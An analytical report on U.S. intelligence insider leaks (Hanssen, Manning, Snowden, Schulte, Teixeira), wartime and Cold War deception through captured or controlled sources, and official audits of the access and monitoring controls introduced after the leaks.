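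Developers on this network shared administrator passwords and could open old data indefinitely. The CIA had not divided most of its sensitive cyber weapons into compartments, and it had no effective controls on removable media. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". But it noted that the network had met all the agency's requirements at the time. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also blamed Congress. In his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, he said Congress had made a mistake by exempting intelligence agencies from the basic cybersecurity rules that bind other departments.

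A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a developer who had also been a temporary administrator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* summarises evidence from his trials showing that the CIA had seen a warning sign. Managers moved Schulte to another branch and took him off a project after he had a dispute with a colleague. He used his administrator's rights to restore his own access to the project. The CIA noticed, warned him, and ordered those rights transferred to another division.

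However, Schulte had already opened a secret administrator session, which kept working after he lost his rights. On April 20, 2016, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his rights, copy the tool archives from the backups, return the network to its earlier state and delete hundreds of log files. Monitoring that depends on logs does not work against an administrator who can delete them.

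The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a folder containing the finished versions of the tools. The CIA had protected this folder better than other material on the same network. That protection may have kept the folder from being leaked, but the folder was also several terabytes, which made it harder to remove.

### Teixeira and later cases

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. The systems carried Top Secret material, so he needed a Top Secret clearance. His job did not require him to read the intelligence, but from 2022 he read and copied reports on the war in Ukraine and other subjects and shared them with friends on Discord, an online chat service. Some images spread to other sites, newspapers reported on them in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him a week later.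 He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The Air Force Inspector General reported in 2023 that colleagues had caught Teixeira taking notes on classified material and that supervisors had told him to stop looking up intelligence unrelated to his work, but he continued. Three members of the unit knew enough to have a duty to inform security officials and chose not to. The inspector general thought a report from any of them would probably have ended the leaks months earlier.

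The unit had also blurred the need-to-know rule by inviting technical staff to intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general concluded that this made it harder for colleagues to question what Teixeira was reading. The Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023).

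Prosecutors have since brought smaller cases. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to leaking secret documents, including some about Israel's preparations to strike Iran. He printed documents at work and photographed them at home. In May 2025 prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, an employee of the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, with trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. They alleged that he copied them by hand onto a notepad. Neither method involves the bulk downloads that agencies learned to look for after Manning, and software that blocks CDs does not prevent copying by hand.

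### Hanssen, before need-to-share

The older need-to-know rule did not prevent large leaks, which is evidence against need-to-share being their main cause. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, on and off, from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He handed over about 6,000 pages, and Moscow executed some of the Russians he named.

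William Webster, who later led the Fort Hood inquiry, also chaired the commission that reviewed FBI security after Hanssen's arrest. The commission reported in 2002 that Hanssen had heavily used the FBI's electronic case system, which any agent could search. He looked up secret investigations and regularly searched for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. Agents could restrict access to a case, but many did not know how or made mistakes. The system recorded Hanssen's searches, but nobody reviewed the records. The FBI identified Hanssen only after it bought his file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

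The FBI was already using the case system for internal convenience before the September 11 attacks. Its official rule was need-to-know, but its software gave agents much wider access than the rule allowed. The commission also reported that, soon after the attacks, managers lifted the system's restrictions and opened secret surveillance material to FBI staff generally. This was within a year of Hanssen's arrest. The government therefore knew what a disloyal employee could do with an open, unmonitored database before it made wider sharing its policy.

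### Did need-to-share cause the leaks?

| Insider and job | What he or she took | Main weakness | How it came to light | Role of sharing between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen, FBI agent | About 6,000 pages over two decades | Open case system; nobody read the logs | The FBI bought a Russian file | Little or none |
| Manning, Army analyst | About 750,000 documents in seven months | Open collections; CD writers; no alarms | She told an acquaintance | Decisive for the cables |
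| Snowden, NSA contractor | An estimated 1.5 million documents in ten months | Administrator rights; removable media | The press published documents | Partial |
| Schulte, CIA developer | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Administrator rights; no monitoring of user activity | WikiLeaks published descriptions | Little or none |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard technician | Hundreds of documents from 2022 to 2023 | Colleagues saw warning signs and stayed silent | Images spread online | Substantial |

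The effect of sharing policy is clearest in Manning's case. If the State Department had not put its cables on SIPRNet for other agencies to use, an Army analyst in Iraq could not have copied them all, whether or not the alarms worked. Teixeira, too, could read about Ukraine from Cape Cod only because agencies published intelligence on a common Top Secret network. Snowden collected some of his files from that network, but took others from internal NSA systems and colleagues' drives. Miller therefore had some basis for complaining, a year after Manning's arrest, that need-to-share had "swung the pendulum much too far". He wanted a middle course, with information reaching people who can use it without going into databases open to everyone.

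Collins, who had helped write the 2004 law that promoted sharing, drew the opposite lesson. She blamed Manning's leak on an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls" and warned against returning to the habits of the years before September 11. Hanssen's spying and Schulte's theft both support her view. Schulte stole from a network that belonged to one part of one agency, and the agency had never asked its developers to share their tools with the rest of the government.

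The number of people with access mattered less than the debate suggests. That number affects the odds that somebody will betray a secret, but the scale of Manning's leak depended on how many files her one account could open. If the State Department had kept the same number of readers but limited each to cables about the countries they worked on, the chance of a leak would have stayed about the same, but a leaker would have had much less to give away. Schulte, who leaked from a far smaller network, also did enormous damage.

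Administrators pose a separate problem that neither need-to-know nor need-to-share was designed to solve. Analysts get access based on the subjects they study, but administrators must be able to move, copy and repair files on any subject. Snowden and Schulte used those abilities to get around limits that bound other people, so an agency that applied need-to-know perfectly to its analysts would still have been vulnerable to both men. Separating the ability to maintain files from the ability to read them requires technical measures, such as encryption or a second person's approval.

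Monitoring was weak in every case. The FBI had logs that nobody read, SIPRNet lacked adequate means of detecting unusual behaviour, and the CIA kept some logs on the developers' network but had no system for monitoring what users did there. Members of Teixeira's unit noticed him but failed to act. Amit Yoran, a former federal cybersecurity official, said in Scientific American's *WikiLeaks Breach Highlights Insider Security Threat* that classified networks had strong outer defences but had been "very trusting" of anyone already inside. Better monitoring would probably have caught Manning, whose downloads looked nothing like normal reading. Snowden would have been harder to detect because copying files in bulk was part of his job.

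Defenders of need-to-share can fairly say that the WMD Commission proposed wide access together with close monitoring, and that agencies never tried the combination. But opening a database is quick and pleases the people who want to use it, whereas monitoring costs money and few people value it until something goes wrong. The FBI, the Pentagon and the CIA all opened systems before they could monitor them properly. Anyone proposing wider access should expect the same unless the safeguards are in place first.

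These cases are also unrepresentative of what insiders do. Manning, Snowden and Schulte intended their material to be published, so the public found out. The CIA task force admitted that if Schulte had given the tools to a foreign government and nobody had published them, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". Hanssen went undetected for two decades. A spy who takes a few valuable documents each year for a foreign service may do more harm than someone who publishes a million, but will rarely appear in a comparison based on volume. Limits on bulk copying would do little to stop such a spy, but restricting which subjects each person may read might help a great deal.

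### Harm and the whistleblowing defence

The government said that Manning's leaks had put lives at risk, and Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that the leaks had endangered people who had tried to cooperate with the United States. An internal assessment by a Defense Department task force in 2011 was more mixed. It concluded "with high confidence" that the Iraq files would have no direct personal impact on current or former American leaders in Iraq, according to The Week's *The Department of Defense secretly concluded Chelsea Manning's intelligence leaks did not*. The Washington Times (2017) reports that the task force also warned that another set of documents could cause "serious damage" to intelligence sources, informants and the Afghan population.

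This assessment does not show that Manning did no harm, though her supporters took it as proof. Its finding about Iraq concerned only American leaders, and a possible danger to Afghan informants is serious. Ashden Fein, who prosecuted her, told Homeland Security Today that many senior officials had testified under oath about damage they had personally observed. The leaks also did visible diplomatic damage. Miller noted that the American ambassadors in Mexico City and Quito lost their posts over candid remarks in their cables.

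Those who defend the leaks point to what the public learned. Manning's releases included a video of an American helicopter crew killing a group of people in Iraq, including two journalists. Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised that programme, and Congress voted to end it a month later. Gellman added that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo began encrypting the links between their data centres after he and a colleague reported that the NSA was tapping such links. The House Intelligence Committee would count the NSA's loss of access as damage, but Gellman asked whether it was a proper response to government overreach. The harm the leaks did depends partly on whether the secret programmes were legitimate.

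American law gives little weight to that question. A contractor counts as a whistleblower if he takes evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or Congress, but not if he takes it to a newspaper. The committee found no sign that Snowden had tried official channels, although he claimed to have told more than ten officials of his concerns. The committee also argued that other rules would have protected him from retaliation, though it conceded that the main whistleblower statute for intelligence staff did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. Gellman cited a *Washington Post* investigation that found the claim of protection largely incorrect.

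Snowden has said that he would return to the United States if he could tell a jury that he had acted in the public interest, but The Intercept notes that the Espionage Act does not permit this defence. In 2018 a military appeals court held that the First Amendment gave Manning no right to make her disclosures, according to the Knight Institute's *United States v. Manning* (2018). The court also upheld her 35-year sentence, The Washington Times (2018) reported, although President Obama had already commuted it and she was free.

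The number of documents taken is the hardest fact for the leakers' defenders to explain. A person who finds evidence of a crime can release that evidence, but Manning could not have read most of the cables she gave to WikiLeaks, so she could not have judged whether each one exposed wrongdoing. The committee doubted that even Snowden knew everything in his collection, and it found that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence matters unrelated to privacy. Snowden's defenders can answer that he left the choice of what to publish to journalists, who by August 2016 had published or cited less than 0.1 per cent of the estimated total. This reduced the harm from publication, but each extra copy of the full collection gave foreign intelligence services another chance to steal it.

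Splitting a secret programme into compartments limits what a disloyal employee can leak. It also limits whistleblowing, because fewer honest employees can discover an illegal programme and report it to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

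## Histories of deception through secret channels

Manning, Snowden and Schulte took secrets out of their organisations, but an adversary can also feed false information into an organisation by taking control of a source it trusts. Secrecy affects how well this works, because few people who use secret information can see where it came from. German intelligence deceived Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) in this way from 1942 to 1944, and Soviet and Russian intelligence later deceived the CIA. The British also used this method against Germany during the Second World War, and they needed strict secrecy to succeed.

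### The captured radios in the Netherlands

Britain created SOE in 1940 to support sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. In November 1941 it parachuted a radio operator, Huub Lauwers, and a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, into the Netherlands. An informer betrayed Lauwers the following March, and the Germans forced him to keep transmitting to London as if he were free.

SOE had prepared for this by agreeing with each operator on security checks, which were deliberate errors to include in every message. An enemy who had the radio and the code but did not know the checks would leave them out, and so could an operator acting under duress. Lauwers let the Germans use a false check and, according to The Independent, was confident that London would spot it. Instead, London told him to expect another agent, whom the Germans caught when he landed on March 27. Lauwers even worked the letters CAU and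 GHT into his messages, without result.

An operator's security check could reveal that he had been captured. The Germans captured Willem van der Reyden, an operator for the foreign intelligence service MI6, in February 1942, and he left out his check when they made him transmit. MI6 then broke off contact with him, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. SOE carried on despite receiving the same kind of warning.

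A frightened operator in a hurry can leave out a check by mistake. If free operators forget their checks in one message out of five, one missing check means little, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in ten million times. That calculation assumes each lapse is independent, however, and some operators may have been careless every time, so London needed other evidence to rule out carelessness.

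Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, handled messages from agents in many countries and noticed that only the Dutch ones never contained coding mistakes. An operator careless enough to forget every security check should also have made coding errors. Marks suspected that German cryptographers were encoding the messages at a desk, so he sent a garbled message that no ordinary agent could have decoded. The reply showed that somebody had read it. On another occasion, SOE ended a message to the Netherlands with HH, for "Heil Hitler", the usual German sign-off, and the operator at the other end answered HH at once.

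Marks could make the comparison because he had access to more than one country's material. His superior told him not to discuss it with anyone. In January 1943 Marks reported his suspicions to SOE's leaders, who did not pass them to the Dutch section or other services and did nothing for months. British aircraft dropped at least 15 more agents between February and May, and the Germans arrested all of them on landing.

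The Royal Air Force had its own evidence of the deception. Its crews reached the Netherlands unopposed and found landing areas that were "too bloody perfect", then came under fire on the way home. They lost 12 aircraft in less than a year. Because of these losses, the air force stopped the flights after May 1943, while SOE still trusted the radios.

Much of the story about the codes comes from Marks's 1998 memoir, and he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. The evidence for the missing checks and the aircraft losses does not depend on his memory.

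SOE's leaders had reasons to avoid the obvious conclusion that their agents' radios had been captured. They were competing with MI6, which, according to Englandspiel.eu's *Secret services*, controlled the stations that received all of SOE's messages. They also had few other successes to show. Van der Mandele, an economist who wrote about the affair, counted only two before March 1943, the secret armies in France and the destruction of a heavy water plant in Norway. He suggested that psychologists would diagnose "tunnel vision" where earlier writers had seen stupidity, and pointed out that other SOE sections had also missed signs of captured radios. The historian M. R. D. Foot attributed the disaster to good German police work and incompetence in London. Incompetence is the more widely accepted explanation, though some people in the Netherlands suspected a traitor in SOE or a deliberate sacrifice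 to hide invasion plans.

SOE arranged landings by radio, so the Germans could also expand the deception by using one captured set to collect the next agents, some of whom brought their own radios and codes. London then received reports of thriving resistance groups and successful sabotage from several stations. The reports seemed to confirm one another, but they all came from the same German office. SOE had also sent its agents without the addresses of contacts or safe houses. This meant they could not reveal addresses under interrogation, but it left them dependent on whoever met them when they arrived.

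Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped in the autumn of 1943 and told the Dutch legation in Switzerland what had happened. To discredit them before they reached London, Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, sent a radio message, supposedly from another agent, saying that the two men had gone over to the Germans. The British imprisoned them until after the Normandy landings in June 1944. Holding them for questioning was reasonable, since an escape can be staged. But the British should have given the accusation almost no weight, because it came over the same radio network that the two men said was compromised.

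Giskes ended the operation himself on April 1, 1944, with a mocking message that promised future agents the same reception. The Germans had captured 54 of the agents SOE sent from Britain, and only four of them survived. One of the dead was Leo Andringa, whose mission was to study a possible sea route and recruit saboteurs. The register *Dutch Agents 1940* records that he was arrested a month after he landed in March 1942 and died at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944.

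That same month, British airborne troops landed at Arnhem under orders not to cooperate with the Dutch resistance, which British commanders no longer trusted after false sources had deceived the British. Genuine resistance members could have supplied intelligence and communications that the troops badly needed.

### The CIA's tainted reports from Russia

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer working on counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985. That year he betrayed ten CIA sources, at least nine of whom died. CIA director Deutch (1995) explained in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* that Ames had also enabled Moscow to pass "carefully selected 'feed' material" through sources it controlled. Feed usually contains a good deal of truth, because a source who supplies only falsehoods is soon found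 out.

Ames gave Moscow the CIA's methods for testing whether an agent was genuine, and he tried hard to learn about American double-agent operations. He also handed over finished intelligence reports, which could show the KGB what American analysts believed. An insider's leak can therefore help an adversary deceive by revealing the tests a false source must pass and how analysts received earlier falsehoods.

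The KGB even found a way to make the CIA accept people whom the CIA believed to be plants. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a Soviet disinformation campaign to protect Ames that included a false volunteer, Aleksandr Zhomov. In 1987 Zhomov offered to explain how the Soviets had caught the CIA's agents, and supplied documents that attributed the captures to surveillance and luck. He also promised to identify future KGB plants, on condition that the CIA treat them as genuine so that the KGB would not realise someone was leaking.

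CIA officers suspected some sources as early as 1986, when the Soviets were arresting and executing the agents Ames had named. The agency's rules allowed officers to pass on reports from a double agent if they clearly labelled the source as doubtful. According to Risen's *Spy’s Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, Deutch said in December 1995 that the CIA had sent out 35 reports from double agents without proper disclosure, and another 60 from sources it had some suspicions about. These 95 were about a tenth of the roughly 900 reports the damage assessment team had identified from 1985 to 1994. The true number may be higher, because the team had not reviewed every report from suspect sources.

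The reports went to the Defense Department and other policymakers, and some of the information reached the White House. By Deutch's count, three of the 95 went to the president. A month earlier Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, had said that 11 of the 35 reports from double agents went to presidents. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two counts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) named President Bush and President-elect Clinton among the recipients of information that Moscow controlled.

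Some of the CIA's closely held "blue border" reports contained false information from the KGB. The Independent described tainted reports like these being hand-delivered to a president. Restricting who could read them did not keep the false information out, because it entered at the source. The special handling may also have made the reports more persuasive, if readers took it as a sign of quality.

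The officers responsible do not seem to have been trying to deceive anyone. The reports chief of the CIA's Soviet division and other mid-level officers believed that much of the material was genuine and that they had screened out the disinformation. They feared a warning would distract readers from valuable intelligence. The Pentagon was pressing them for Soviet military secrets, and the division needed sources after losing so many agents. Some members of Congress thought the CIA had kept quiet to protect the sources. Some CIA officials denied any failure and insisted they had identified the dubious sources properly. The Senate committee rejected that defence, finding that the CIA's operations directorate "either failed to inform or misinformed" its readers.

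In March 1991 the CIA's inspector general criticised the Soviet division's counterintelligence work in an 80-page report. Three former CIA directors said they had never seen it, although an agency spokesman confirmed that the office of one of them, William Webster, had received it. The three also argued that the inspector general had not highlighted the problem of false reporting.

Investigators disagreed about the damage. Specter suggested that inflated estimates of Soviet strength might have led to billions of dollars of spending on unnecessary weapons. Deutch said the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin", and he found no major case in which the Soviets had manipulated arms control negotiators into a concession. Preliminary studies by the State and Defense departments found that the reports had played no significant role in policy or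 budget decisions. Both departments were judging their own decisions, but the finding is plausible because large weapons programmes rarely depend on a single spy.

The effect on what people believed is harder to dismiss. According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), the CIA's damage assessment confirmed that tainted reports had led the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military capability. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, called the wider history of false agents a "massive but largely ignored intelligence failure", in an article that the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarised. Fischer had sued the agency in 1996, so he was not a neutral critic.

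### How hiding a source disarms the reader

An intelligence agency hides a source's identity because a leak could get the source killed. But readers need to know something about a source to decide how far to believe it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new Soviet missile can defeat American radar. A source the reader believes to be right nine times out of ten then reports that it can. The reader should now be 90 per cent confident. But if the KGB controls the source and would have sent that report whatever the truth, the reader should have stayed at 50 per cent. The text of the report is the same in both cases, so the reader can tell which one applies only by knowing more about the source.

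Readers who know nothing about the sources of reports can also mistake repetition for confirmation. They may think three reports from one controlled agent come from three witnesses, just as officers in London thought the messages from captured Dutch radios came from independent sources.

Readers can assess reports without knowing the agent's name if they know whether two reports share a source, how the source got the information, and whether anyone who knows the source has doubts. The CIA's labelling rule was meant to warn readers of such doubts. *The Central Intelligence Agency*, a chapter from the 1996 report of a commission on American intelligence, criticised the distribution of "insufficiently caveated reporting" from known double agents. The rule failed because the warnings had to be written by the people whose work they would discredit, and readers could not tell when a warning was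 missing.

To address this, Deutch let a few outsiders learn more about a source than the label disclosed, though most readers still saw only the label. He set up a review process for sensitive reports under the National Intelligence Council, which serves all the agencies, and brought analysts and counterintelligence officers into new cases from the beginning.

Even a warning label carries some risk. Since Ames was passing finished reports to Moscow, the KGB might have learned from a printed warning which of its plants the CIA had detected, and could then have replaced them with better ones. That would have been a smaller loss than leaving policymakers to treat the reports as genuine, but it is a reason to share the details of a suspicion with fewer people than the warning itself.

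In both failures, the people best placed to raise the alarm had the most to lose from raising it. SOE's leaders needed a Dutch network, and the CIA's Soviet division needed Soviet sources. Secrecy let them decide among themselves whether to trust these sources, and their opponents gave them reasons to distrust outside evidence. Wider circulation would have helped most if it had reached people with independent evidence, such as the air force's losses or Marks's comparison with other countries.

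### The Double-Cross system

In the summer of 1942, SOE was falling for captured radios run by the Germans and parachuting agents into German hands. British intelligence was also using captured radios to deceive Germany. In the Double-Cross system, the security service MI5 turned German agents in Britain into double agents, who reported to Germany what the British wanted it to believe. On July 15, Lieutenant-Colonel Robertson, whose section ran the agents, told the supervising W Board that MI5 controlled all the active German spy networks in Britain.

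The system's greatest success came in 1944, when double agents helped persuade German commanders that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main invasion would come near Calais. As a result, the Germans kept forces there for weeks.

Britain's deception of Germany through double agents depended on compartmentation, because anyone could have ended it by telling Berlin one fact, that the agents were working for Britain. Germany could then have worked out what the British were hiding by looking at what the false reports had in common. Aldrich Ames did this sort of damage when he told Moscow about American double-agent operations.

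The few people who knew the Double-Cross secret could see most of the relevant evidence. The Twenty Committee, which John Masterman chaired, brought together MI5, MI6 and the armed services to decide what the agents could say. Its members could compare messages from different agents and correct contradictions before the Germans saw them. British codebreakers were reading German intelligence traffic, so MI5 could check whether Berlin believed the agents. SOE, by contrast, divided its evidence among coders, the Dutch section and the air force, and left the decision to people who did not combine it.

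Double-Cross was less complete than its managers suggested. Masterman claimed in 1972 that Britain "actively ran and controlled" the German espionage system in the country. The official historian Michael Howard supported this in 1990 because the service monitoring illicit radio signals had found no uncontrolled agents. *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, on the history blog Coldspur, calls the claim an "article of faith". A listening service cannot rule out a spy who stayed silent or whose signals it missed. One German agent, who used the name ter Braak, lived in Cambridge for months without MI5 finding him, and died there in 1941. Germany's own messages are better evidence of control because they showed which agents Berlin was relying on.

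### How far three cases can take the argument

These cases show that a secretive organisation can be deceived through a channel it trusts, and that hiding sources can delay discovery, but they don't show how often this happens. Historians know about the Dutch radios because two prisoners escaped and Giskes gave up the pretence, and about the tainted reports because the FBI caught Ames. As with leaks, the record omits cases that nobody discovered. It also largely omits false sources that a careful officer rejected at once, as MI6 did when van der Reyden left out his check.

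Three cases also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of their other differences. SOE was a new wartime organisation with poor training, the CIA had a traitor inside, and the managers of Double-Cross could read their enemy's messages. Better codebreaking might have exposed Giskes without any change in who saw SOE's files. According to the WMD Commission, false reports about Iraq survived for years even though they circulated widely.

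## Audits of the restrictions that followed the leaks

American agencies responded to the leaks of 2010 and 2013 by making secret files harder to copy, checking users' identities more strictly and watching what people did on classified networks. They did much less to decide who needed which files. Auditors have since examined many of these measures, and their reports are the best public evidence of how well an agency can tighten access. By 2025 the government was again ordering agencies to open their data, although some had not finished putting the earlier measures in place.

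### The first restrictions

The State Department closed its cable database to SIPRNet users in November 2010, when WikiLeaks announced that it was about to publish the cables. Patrick Kennedy told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the database stayed open on a Top Secret network that fewer people could read, and that State was still sending cables to other agencies by its older route. State had suspected since August that cables might become public and had told its ambassadors to study the database's contents. But it left the database open on SIPRNet for about three more months, during which any other user could have copied what Manning had copied.

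Moving the database to a Top Secret network shut out everyone who had only a Secret clearance. It would not by itself have shut out Manning, who had a Top Secret clearance, according to Inquirer Technology's *US says Manning leak hurt human rights work*. Teixeira's leaks later showed that a Top Secret network can have the same weakness. The new system also required users to justify reading the cables. This probably mattered more, because someone finally had an occasion to ask whether a user's work required them.

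The Defense Department concentrated on limiting copying. By March 2011, Takai and Ferguson testified, it had disabled writing to CDs and other removable media on all but about 12 per cent of SIPRNet computers. Security software blocked copying and reported every attempt on most of the restricted machines, while technicians deleted the CD-writing program or removed the drive on the others. The remaining computers could still write, under strict controls such as requiring two people for a transfer, because units had to move data to weapons and to allied networks.

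This was a sensible answer to Manning's method, and the department had at least considered beforehand how much it would hinder units in the field. But 12 per cent is still a lot of computers on a network with at least 400,000 users. Even if ten people shared each one, about 4,800 could still write to a disc.

The department also planned to issue 500,000 identity cards to SIPRNet users by the end of 2012, and to make every web server on the network require them by the middle of 2013. The cards replaced passwords and tied each request for a file to a named person. This makes an investigation much easier and may deter someone who expects to be traced, but it does not establish whether the person needs the file.

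Monitoring was further behind. In 2011 the department was preparing to test an NSA program that picked out suspicious events from the logs its computers already kept. Takai and Ferguson said commercial tools could do much more but were expensive to run, even on small networks where all the computers were alike.

Intelligence officials expected the leak to make agencies less willing to share. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called the leak "a big yellow flag" and predicted a "chilling effect on the need to share", according to ASIS International's *WikiLeaks' Information-Sharing Fallout*. He favored "appropriate, reasonable compartmentalization" in response. Dale Meyerrose, a retired general who had been the intelligence agencies' information-sharing executive, agreed but doubted that anything could reliably stop a determined insider, whom he compared to a pilot who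 decides to fly into the ground.

### Searching titles without opening cables

Kennedy said State was considering a website that would restore some of what SIPRNet users had lost. Cleared staff could search for cables by keyword, but they would see only each cable's metadata, such as its subject line. To read a cable, they would have to ask their own agency, which would decide whether their work required it and, if so, supply the text from the copies State had already sent.

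The design separates discovery from retrieval, which the collection had offered together. A user who copied everything on the site would get 250,000 subject lines instead of 250,000 cables. Some subject lines are sensitive, but the loss would be far smaller.

How well the system would work depends on whether searches cover only the subject lines or the full text of cables. A search of subject lines will miss a cable that names a suspect in the ninth paragraph, and in counterterrorism that may be the detail that matters. A full-text search that displays only subject lines will find that cable, but a patient user can then learn what the hidden text contains through repeated searches. If a search for a politician's name and the word "informant" returns a result, for example, the user learns that both appear in the same cable. Full-text search is more useful, but the system would have to limit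 and record searches as well as downloads.

### The only testimony about lost benefits

Officials rarely spoke in public about the drawbacks of the restrictions. Susan Swart, the State Department's former chief information officer, did so at Manning's sentencing hearing in August 2013. She testified that tightening access had undone the benefits the system was meant to provide (Reuters 2013).

Fuller (2013), in *Govt. wants to blame Manning for harm yet to come*, described the main benefit, which was that officials in other agencies could search for any cable they wanted instead of waiting for State to send it. Fuller was writing for Manning's support network but had no obvious reason to exaggerate this part of the testimony, which helped the prosecution.

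Swart's evidence is plausible but limited. Prosecutors called her to show how much harm Manning had done, and she was defending a system her own office had run. She still believed that its intent was right and that people with clearances could be expected to handle secrets properly. The published accounts don't say how many people had used the database, how many searches they made, or what they failed to find after it closed. Agencies also kept receiving cables through the older route, so the closure mainly affected the unexpected readers need-to-share was designed for, whose agencies had not thought to ask for cables on a subject in advance.

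### Executive Order 13587

President Obama combined these efforts into a government-wide policy in October 2011 with the White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011). The order required classified information to be "shared immediately with authorized users around the world", but by "sophisticated and vigilant means" that kept it secure.

The order created new bodies to supervise the networks but left the rules on who may see what largely unchanged. A White House fact sheet describes a steering committee of senior officials and an Insider Threat Task Force, which was to design a programme for detecting disloyal or careless staff. The Defense Department and the NSA became jointly responsible for writing technical standards and checking whether agencies followed them.

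An insider threat programme is a team inside an agency that combines what different offices know about an employee. The security office may know that someone has unexplained debts, a supervisor may know about a grievance, and the network's logs may show downloads at midnight. To combine this information, the team needs to see a good deal of private information about the staff it watches.

The White House issued minimum standards for these programmes in November 2012, according to *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, a notice to contractors from DCSA, the Defense Department's security agency. By then, Snowden had been copying files at the NSA for about four months. The NSA was helping to set safeguards for the rest of the government, but it had not yet protected its own files from an administrator who could copy them to a removable drive.

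The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Insider Threats* (2015) that the parts of the Defense Department it examined had begun insider-threat programmes that included all six minimum standards. For example, they had started training everyone with a clearance to recognise warning signs.

The auditors could not tell, however, whether the programmes were adequate. The components had not done risk assessments because the department had given them no guidance on including them. According to Homeland Security Today, GAO warned that without these assessments the components might be unable to determine whether their security measures were sufficient. A component could therefore meet all six standards without knowing which of its files a disloyal employee could most easily take. The components had also identified technical and policy changes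 that would help, but the department was not consistently collecting this information.

### The NSA's forty initiatives

The NSA began a programme called Secure-the-Net in June 2013, immediately after Snowden's leak. It eventually had 40 initiatives, which tightened controls on computers and data and increased oversight of staff. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

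Congress wanted an independent check of the initiatives, so the Department of Defense Inspector General spent the first half of 2016 examining seven of them. The seven were chosen because they involved the greatest risks, and all concerned privileged users such as Snowden. The Inspector General's staff visited sites in the Washington area, Texas, Utah and North Carolina.

| Initiative | Auditors' judgement | Main finding |
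|---|---|---|
| Design a new model of system administration | Carried out | Administrators now had tiers of access that depended on their tasks |
| Count the administrators | Carried out | The NSA removed rights from people who did not need them |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly carried out | Auditors found unlocked server racks at three sites |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly carried out | The NSA had not included all high-risk users |
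| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effectively carried out | The technology did not cover all their activities |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively carried out | The number kept rising after the NSA began registering them |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effectively carried out | The number rose over the following year |

The two completed initiatives were improvements. Under the new model, an administrator who looked after one kind of machine no longer needed the same rights as one who ran the whole network. But both initiatives consisted largely of making a plan or a count, and the work that would have hindered a dishonest administrator was unfinished.

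The two-person rule shows that a control can be in place and still be ineffective. It is meant to stop an administrator from being alone with the machines that hold the secrets. NSA staff followed the procedures for deciding who could enter the rooms, but the auditors found racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Two people could enter a large room together and then work in different aisles, leaving each of them alone with unlocked equipment.

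The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users was flawed from the start because it did not know how many it had before Snowden's leak. Officials had relied on a spreadsheet kept by hand, which they no longer had by the time of the audit. Between July and September 2013, the agency removed privileged access from a group of users and made them apply by email, with a reason, to get it back, but it did not do the same for the rest. It then reported a reduction, although it could not document the number before or after. Once it began enrolling people in the new system, the total rose steadily.

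Data transfer agents are the people authorised to move files on and off a network with removable media, so having fewer of them limits the opportunities to remove files. The NSA's list of these agents, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency required everyone who wanted this authority to apply. It had an unsupported estimate of how many agents it already had. Because it received fewer applications than that, it counted the difference as a reduction and declared the initiative complete in March.

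An agency can't show that it has reduced its number of transfer agents by comparing a guess with a later count. Suppose it guesses that it has 1,000 agents and then receives 800 applications. It can report a cut of 200, but if it really started with 750, the number has risen by 50. The real figures are still secret, but the auditors found that the number of approved agents kept rising for the next twelve months. The deputy chief information officer told them that the exercise had been meant to find and vet the agents, not to reduce their number. That was a worthwhile aim, but the NSA had reported a reduction.

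The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy. The same official repeatedly told them that the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after the programme began. Staff sometimes wrote the internal report on an initiative after the agency had declared the initiative complete.

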